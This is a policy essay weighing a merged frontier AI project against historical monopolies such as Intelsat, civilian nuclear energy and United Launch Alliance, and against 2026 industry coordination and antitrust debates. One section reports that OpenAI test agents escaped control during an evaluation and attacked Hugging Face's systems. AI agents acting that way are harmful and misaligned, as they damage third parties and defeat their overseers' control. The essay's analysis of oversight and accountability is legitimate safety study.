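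Hadshar and MacAskill make a more convincing case about how to found a joint project than about how to open one. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members of Intelsat could expect a stronger position at the next negotiation. Hadshar and MacAskill note that if American dominance in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to trade away its later influence.

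### Private satellites and privatisation

The permanent agreement allowed members to set up separate satellite systems, but under Article XIV(d), a member that wanted one for international public telecommunications had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid causing it "significant economic harm". According to a legal text on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency, the agreement never defined how much harm was significant. This probably made investors nervous about starting a rival, but it also made it hard for Intelsat to show that any particular rival was unacceptable.

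For more than a decade Intelsat had almost no competition for international satellite services. The Soviet Union founded a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic satellite systems took some of Intelsat's business in the 1970s, and regional ones took more in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition was in the national interest. PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Fibre-optic cables soon took most of the telephone calls.

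The new satellite companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and paid no tax in many countries. Intelsat's own managers complained that decisions took too long when so many governments had to agree. The United States was also less interested in keeping an intergovernmental system, because the end of the Cold War had made it less important to win over developing countries. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

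The ORBIT Act of March 2000 required Intelsat to give up its legal privileges and to have a board largely independent of its former owners, most of them state telephone companies. Congress could not order Intelsat's 148 member countries to make these changes, but it could tell the FCC to consider Intelsat's compliance when deciding whether to license it to serve customers in the United States. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company.

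The old owners held 86% of the new company at first and still held 77% in May 2004, while Congress and the FCC kept postponing a required sale of shares to the public. According to Satellite Today's *FCC Says Intelsat In Compliance With ORBIT Act* (2005), the FCC found the next year that their ownership had fallen enough and let Intelsat offer new services, including direct-to-home television. In 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the company that had first challenged it.

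It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the ORBIT Act. Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed thought foreign markets had become more open, but they mainly credited trade agreements and the worldwide privatisation of telephone companies. GAO interviewed only five satellite companies and six experts, but the timing supports their view, since Intelsat had decided to privatise before Congress passed the law. The law probably mattered more for how independent the private company would be.

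### Private companies and nuclear energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a much stricter monopoly than Intelsat had. It transferred the wartime bomb programme to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. With minor exceptions, the government also owned the facilities that produced it. Private companies could not own a power reactor or patent a method of producing fissile material, and the Act kept most technical information secret.

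Congress did not intend all of this to be permanent. The Act listed stronger competition among private companies as one of its aims. Whenever the AEC thought a civilian use of atomic energy had become practical, it had to report to the president on the likely social, economic and international effects, and recommend new laws. The president then had to send the report to Congress. The Act thus provided a way to reconsider the monopoly, but it set no date and left the timing to the agency that ran the monopoly.

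Pressure for change had several sources. Electric utilities and equipment makers wanted to build power stations, and from 1951 the AEC let groups of them study its secret reactor work. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the subject in 1953. President Eisenhower favoured private industry and wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries, which the 1946 Act largely prevented. American officials also worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would be the first to sell reactors abroad. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954.

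The main opponents in Congress wanted publicly owned power stations. They argued that taxpayers had paid billions of dollars for the technology, and that a few large companies would now profit from it. They prolonged the Senate debate in July 1954 and won some concessions. One required companies to license important nuclear patents to others, and initially covered patents they applied for within five years. The requirement was meant to stop companies that had worked on the government's programme from using what they had learned to shut out everyone else.

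The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, let private companies own and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. But the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. It also kept control of weapons and of uranium enrichment, the process that makes natural uranium usable in most American reactors.

Few companies were willing to build reactors just because they were allowed to, so the AEC offered to pay for research and waive some fuel charges. Companies also feared that one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of government compensation on top of their private insurance. The first large American nuclear power station built with private money, Dresden in Illinois, began operating in 1960.

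Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964 and required the government's last fuel leases to end by mid-1973. Enrichment stayed under government ownership much longer. The government moved its enrichment business into a government-owned corporation in the 1990s and sold it to private investors in 1998, 52 years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The AEC's use of contractors made this opening easier. General Electric and Westinghouse had run laboratories and designed reactors for the government while remaining separate companies, so they had trained engineers ready when the law changed. They later dominated the American reactor market, which suggests the opponents' fears about insiders were reasonable. A merged AI project that hired existing companies as contractors could preserve some potential competitors in the same way.

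Reactors for electricity were also different enough from bombs that Congress could open nuclear power to private companies while keeping them out of nuclear weapons, which the government cared most about controlling. The civilian and military uses of a frontier AI model may be harder to separate, because the same weights could help a company write software and help an army plan an attack. A government that wanted to open civilian AI might therefore have to release the military capability as well, or keep both closed.

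### United Launch Alliance

Boeing and Lockheed Martin were once the only companies that launched medium and heavy satellites for the American government. In May 2005 they agreed to combine these businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which began operating in December 2006. Lockheed Martin said the purpose was to reduce costs (*FTC gives clearance to United Launch Alliance*, 2006). The expected savings were more than $150 million a year (Bergin, *FTC approve United Launch Alliance*, 2006).

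Officials approved the merger although they expected it to harm competition. In a letter that SpaceX quoted, a senior antitrust official wrote that monopolies "almost always lead to higher prices, lower quality and inferior service". The Defense Department conceded that the merger would almost certainly harm competition but considered reliable launches more important.

According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006), the Defense Department thought a single workforce would make fewer mistakes because it would launch more rockets each year, and that each company's rocket would benefit from the other's technology. United Launch Alliance (ULA) would also keep both rocket families, Boeing's Delta and Lockheed Martin's Atlas, so the military could use one if the other failed, though the same company would own both. The FTC gave great weight to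 the department's view and did not try to replace the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

Instead, the FTC imposed three main conditions. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, including its parent companies, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Those two companies had to consider rival launch companies fairly when a government contract let them choose the rocket. All three had to protect confidential information from competitors. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) required ULA to have separate buildings, computer networks and staff badges from its parent companies, and separate teams to help competing satellite makers.

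A compliance officer could inspect ULA's premises and documents and interview its staff with three days' notice. But the Secretary of Defense appointed the officer, and the Secretary of the Air Force had the final say on disputed agreements with satellite makers. The Defense Department was therefore policing a merger it had wanted. A merged AI project would have the same weakness if its main military customer supervised it, although a customer that was overpaying would have some reason to be strict.

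SpaceX, then a small company that had not yet reached orbit, objected in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006). It predicted higher prices and asked the FTC to make ULA give up subsidies that other launch companies did not get, and to stop the Air Force from assigning launches years in advance. The Air Force had already assigned launches through 2011 to Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The FTC (2007) refused, partly because it lacked the legal authority to tell the Air Force how to buy launches.

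### Launch prices and SpaceX's entry

The Defense Department got the reliability it wanted from ULA's rockets, which had an exceptionally good record. But by 2012 the cost per launch had risen enough to trigger a review that the law requires when a weapons programme goes far over budget. Besides the merger, costs rose because the government launched fewer satellites than planned and because engines became more expensive after the Space Shuttle's retirement left suppliers with less work.

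The price of a ULA launch was disputed because the government paid many of the company's fixed costs under a separate contract. At a Senate hearing in March 2014, Elon Musk put ULA's average price at $380 million, while ULA's chief executive said it was $225 million. Musk offered to launch for about $90 million, though the missions were not all comparable.

The FTC had expected a new company to need many years and more than a billion dollars to enter the market. Entry did take many years, but NASA later verified that SpaceX had spent only about $390 million developing its first two rockets, Falcon 1 and Falcon 9. SpaceX survived without military launches because NASA hired it to carry cargo to the International Space Station and commercial customers also bought launches. The merger had left the commercial market open, and the FTC had noted that it was already competitive.

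In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over a large order that ULA had received without competition, and they settled in January 2015. According to SpaceRef's *United States and SpaceX Agree to Settlement*, the Air Force promised to work efficiently on certifying SpaceX's rocket and to open more launches to competition, but it honoured its existing contracts. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for military launches that May. After Russia seized Crimea, Congress had restricted the use of the Russian engines that powered ULA's Atlas rocket, so ULA was in a weaker position than it had been for years.

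SpaceX won its first competitive Air Force contract in April 2016, for $82.7 million, after ULA decided not to bid. An Air Force official said this was about 40% less than the government had been paying. By the end of that year, ULA was advertising its smallest Atlas V for $109 million. This is good evidence that competition reduced prices. However, SpaceX's technology also made launches cheaper, and no one can know how much of the same improvement Boeing and Lockheed Martin would have made if they had stayed rivals.

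The FTC's conditions ended on 1 May 2017, ten years after they took effect. SpaceX was competing with ULA by then, but the conditions would have ended on that date even if SpaceX had failed. In that case, ULA would have kept its monopoly without the rules meant to limit the harm. Governments would create the same risk if they put a time limit on a merged AI project's safeguards but not on its monopoly.

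### Four exit conditions

The three cases differ in whether the founders planned for the monopoly to end, whether a competitor survived outside it, what the legislature could do, and what the monopolist wanted.

| | Intelsat | Civilian nuclear energy | United Launch Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned end | A target date for new terms, but no expiry and no plan to privatise | A duty to report when civilian use became practical, but no date | None for the monopoly, only for its conduct rules |
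| Outside competitor | Regional systems, then PanAmSat and undersea cables | Foreign programmes, but no independent American one | SpaceX, working for NASA and commercial customers |
| Legislature | Congress could restrict access to American customers | Congress could change the law that created the monopoly | Congress could fund rivals and restrict ULA's engines |
| The monopolist's interest | Managers came to want privatisation | The AEC wanted private reactors and could keep weapons | ULA wanted to keep its uncompeted contracts |
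| Time until the first major opening | 8½ years, to the permanent terms of 1973 | 8 years, to the 1954 Act | 8½ years, to SpaceX's certification in 2015 |
| Time until a fuller opening | 37 years, to privatisation | 18 years until companies could own fuel, and 52 until the sale of the enrichment business | 9½ years, to SpaceX's first competitive Air Force contract |

None of these monopolies would have ended automatically. Intelsat's dates still helped, because they required the United States to start negotiating while it was the dominant member. The AEC's duty to report was weaker, since it depended on the agency's own opinion. ULA's founders had planned no exit, yet it faced competition after about as many years as the others took to first open. A planned exit therefore seems less important than having someone able to force the change or take advantage of it.

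The monopolist's cooperation helped open the Intelsat and AEC monopolies, but ULA resisted losing its own. SpaceX could overcome that resistance because the government had never banned other companies from building rockets. If the law had allowed only ULA to build large rockets, SpaceX would have had none to submit for certification. Some designs for a merged AI project would ban frontier training outside the project. Such a ban would remove this kind of competitor, and repealing it would not quickly create a new one.

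A legislature would have the most influence over an AI project that still needed money from the legislature or customers in its country. Congress could pressure Intelsat because the company wanted to do business in the United States. Congress would have had less success if Intelsat could have earned enough elsewhere.

These cases also make government monopolies look easier to open than they are, because all three did open. The US Postal Service still has a legal monopoly, dating from the early republic, on delivering most ordinary letters.

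Even the quickest successful case took eight years to reach its first major opening, more than two years longer than the longest AI takeoff period in Gan's baseline results.

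## What the AI industry of 2026 shows about coordination and control

Even the quickest of those government monopolies took eight years to open. The AI industry moved much faster in 2026. Six technology companies signed a safety accord with the president less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The year's events show how far a few rivals will cooperate when they say they are worried, and how much a government can already make them do. They can't show how a merged project would behave, because none of the leading developers merged.

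### A shared wish to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not promise to slow anything themselves. Supporters of a merger want to remove what the statement called "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

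OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Meta's leaders were divided. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A merged project would pause only if its director wanted to, and that director could as easily share Zuckerberg's views as Zhao's.

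Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies start by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access.

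The companies would agree to a coordinated slowdown, which could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei would not wait for Congress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

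Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Musk first replied only "Dario is right", which does not commit him to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. He then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would develop models as fast as before while the public knew less about them, which is what worries Kokotajlo.

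Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the legal debate, he thinks companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That may be true of a model that misbehaves in front of customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test that involved no sale to customers.

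### Promises and pauses

Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed for the other companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks it, and a board committee makes sure any problems get fixed.

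The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. In December the companies committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

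Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race, because nothing in it limits speed. This may also be why Zuckerberg could call it "a significant positive step", in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces. The accord is good evidence that rivals can agree to audits, but no evidence that they can agree to a pause, which would require each of them to give up much more.

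Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the claim that competition makes developers unwilling to stop. It also shows how little a company's own promise binds it, since Anthropic could rewrite its pledge, just as OpenAI could rewrite its merge-and-assist clause.

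Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. It also paused general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after the July attack, Axios reported in August.

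| Step | Who took it | Who could enforce it | Direct effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Employees of several companies | Nobody | None |
| Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by separate promises | Each company's own managers | None |
| White House accord | Six companies together | Nobody, legally | None |
| Training pause in August | OpenAI alone | OpenAI | Two weeks for part of its training |
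| Delay announced in November | Anthropic alone | Anthropic | At least six weeks for one model |

The companies acted together only where nobody had to slow down. Google does not seem to have matched Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay and not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic kept selling new models too, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

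Those dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which also objects that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. However, the company had told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something.

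Outside evaluators could confirm a pause if the company let them see enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. A merged project would have no domestic competitors to hide its methods from, so it would have a weaker reason to limit access, though it could still cite the risk of foreign spying.

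Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI could fully improve itself. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days and the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Of the two, only the law could provide roughly the extra time that Amodei wanted in September.

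In his November essay, Amodei calls a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. Someone who believes safety requires a long halt therefore has little reason to expect his support, even if every company adopted his plan.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The obstacle is the Sherman Act's ban on agreements in restraint of trade.

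Courts apply this ban in two ways, as Holland & Knight explain. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, are illegal in themselves, and a good motive is no defence. If an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by AI companies to slow down together looks like a restriction on output, while a plan to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, looks much more like a collaboration.

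| What the companies do | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down, or admits evaluators, by its own choice | There is no agreement between rivals, so the ban does not apply |
| Companies share technical details of a cyber threat | Officials said in 2014 that well-designed sharing was unlikely to raise concerns |
| Companies do safety research together | A statute on joint research gives partial protection |
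| Companies agree to limit the pace of development | A court might treat the agreement as illegal in itself |

The 2014 policy does not settle whether companies may agree on pace, capabilities or release dates, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. It asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when the newsletter appeared.

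Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreed slowdown. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have limited their options by the way they talk. He says economists will first ask whether an agreement reduces output, so the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law already protects such agreements as limits that serve a legitimate purpose.

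One danger of joint standards is that companies may agree to do no more than the standards require. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The companies in the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could make a similar agreement if nobody monitors the meetings.

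Amodei's September essay mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads the footnote as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. The scope of the request is unclear. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls Amodei's waiver narrow. However, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

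Officials were mostly unimpressed. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The critics are probably right about research and testing, but coordinating the pace of development is a harder matter. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

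Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google. In a proposed class action filed on 18 September, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their main evidence is that the four companies' leaders publicly agreed with one another on 12 September. This evidence seems thin, since nobody named a common pace and Musk expected research to continue as before. But even a weak suit may make executives more careful about what they discuss.

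If two developers merged, the new company's decision to slow down would not be an agreement between competitors, so this part of the Sherman Act would not apply. But regulators can challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition, as a merger of the five leading American developers obviously would. Congress could pass a special law to allow that merger, but it could also pass a law that set one pace for the five companies without merging them. Antitrust law therefore gives developers a reason to want government help, but not much of a reason to merge.

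### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Davidson and Hadshar expect rival developers to expose one another's faults, but the victim disclosed the most serious known incident of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

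OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, according to Fortune. Holland & Knight call the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

The case is good evidence for outside checks in general. For four days the public knew about the attack while OpenAI apparently did not know it was the attacker. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, nobody else would have had anything to report, and the public would have learned of the incident only if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

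It is weaker evidence for keeping several frontier developers. Hugging Face, the victim, is not a frontier developer, and neither are METR and Redwood. Governments could merge the five American companies without including any of these organisations, and the merged project's agents might still attack other companies.

Competitors did matter after the incident. Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The director of a merged project would have had less reason to discuss the failure so publicly, and there would have been no rival to do so.

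Hugging Face may soon be less independent. On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Hugging Face does not train frontier models, so the purchase would not change the number of frontier developers. But the next time Hugging Face traced an attack to an AI company, that company might be one of Nvidia's largest customers. There is no sign that Nvidia has suppressed anything. Still, the purchase shows that counting developers is not enough, because the organisations that report on them can lose their independence without changing the count.

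### Separate companies with the same contractor

Meta and Google each had an incident in 2026 during testing that involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. The companies have different owners, staff and AI models, and would count as two developers in any of the mathematical models, but a mistake at one small supplier could affect both.

Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a test. If two companies hire separate contractors whose mistakes are unrelated, both tests go wrong one time in 400. If they hire the same contractor and any mistake it makes affects both tests, both go wrong one time in 20. Regulators who counted companies would then mistake a single safeguard for two independent ones.

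Irregular's presence at both incidents does not prove that it caused either. A contractor with many clients will be present at many incidents, however good its work is. If one firm tested models for four of the five leading American companies, and two of the five had incidents at random, there would be a 60% chance that both were its clients. To show correlated failure, investigators would have to find the same cause in both tests. Sharing a contractor can also help, because a firm that learns from an accident with one client can protect the next.

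Safety testing and shareholdings also link the developers. According to aicentral, the government's AI Safety Institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, and the companies share the results with one another. That makes the tests cheaper and easier to compare, but every company could miss a danger that the institute does not know how to look for. Microsoft, which is developing its own models, owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Investments that large give a company less reason to expose a rival's faults.

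The five leading American developers in 2026 are therefore making fewer than five independent attempts at safety. This means a merger would destroy less, but it would still put their remaining differences at risk. An easier way for governments to reduce correlated failure would be to ask companies to use different auditors and vary their tests, which the White House accord does not require.

### What the government could already do

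In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. An elected government arguably has a better claim than a company to decide what its army may do, so the threat by itself was not capture. But officials who wanted to misuse AI could apply the same pressure.

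Anthropic could refuse more easily because it had rivals. OpenAI has its own contract with the Pentagon, so the military did not depend on Anthropic for advanced AI. Having rivals also made the refusal less effective, since Anthropic's restrictions do not apply to other companies' models. A merged project could refuse on behalf of the whole industry, if its leaders were brave enough. But the government would have much more reason to force it to comply, and its leaders could not point to another supplier. The government only threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, so it remains unclear from this episode whether the courts would have upheld an order.

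The government can also control who may use a model. In June, export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5. Its customers could turn to models from other developers, such as OpenAI or Google. Anthropic later continued the line, releasing Fable 5.2 in November.

If Fable 5 had been the only frontier model, officials would have been more reluctant to suspend it, even for a good reason. Having several developers therefore makes export controls easier to use, and these controls work far faster than breaking up a company. They would be less useful against a group that had taken over a project, because they mainly restrict who may receive a technology, and the group could misuse the project's newest model without sending it anywhere.

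Public shareholdings, such as the 5% stakes that OpenAI proposed, would discourage officials from ordering a pause only if pauses lowered the shares' value. Anthropic's share price provides a small test. It was up about 8% early on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares by that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. Investors had also known about part of the delay since October. At most, the case suggests that shareholders will tolerate a delay of six weeks, and a two-year pause would test their tolerance much more.

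On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal policy on AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton would lead it. The Force will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It does not own the companies or choose their research, so it is not a national project. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the United States continues to lead the world in AI, which would make it awkward for the Force to order a slowdown if one were needed.

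Any public body that controlled the pace of AI would itself need checks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised this objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also thinks the leading companies would write the rules to keep others out. His company might gain from lighter regulation, but the criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to a merger. If a regulator failed to restrain five companies, there would still be five separate developers, whereas a captured director of a single project would have the only frontier models.

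Some people want the government to nationalise the developers. Their case is reasonable, since a few executives now make decisions that could endanger everyone, and voters cannot remove them. The government had not nationalised any leading developer by December, so there is no American example to judge, but the events of that autumn give one reason for caution. Several of the companies' leaders asked for help in slowing down, and the president rejected calls for regulation. If the government had owned their companies in September, the decision would have passed from people who said they wanted to slow down to a president who did not. A later president who took the opposite view could use the same ownership to order a pause that the companies had failed to arrange themselves.
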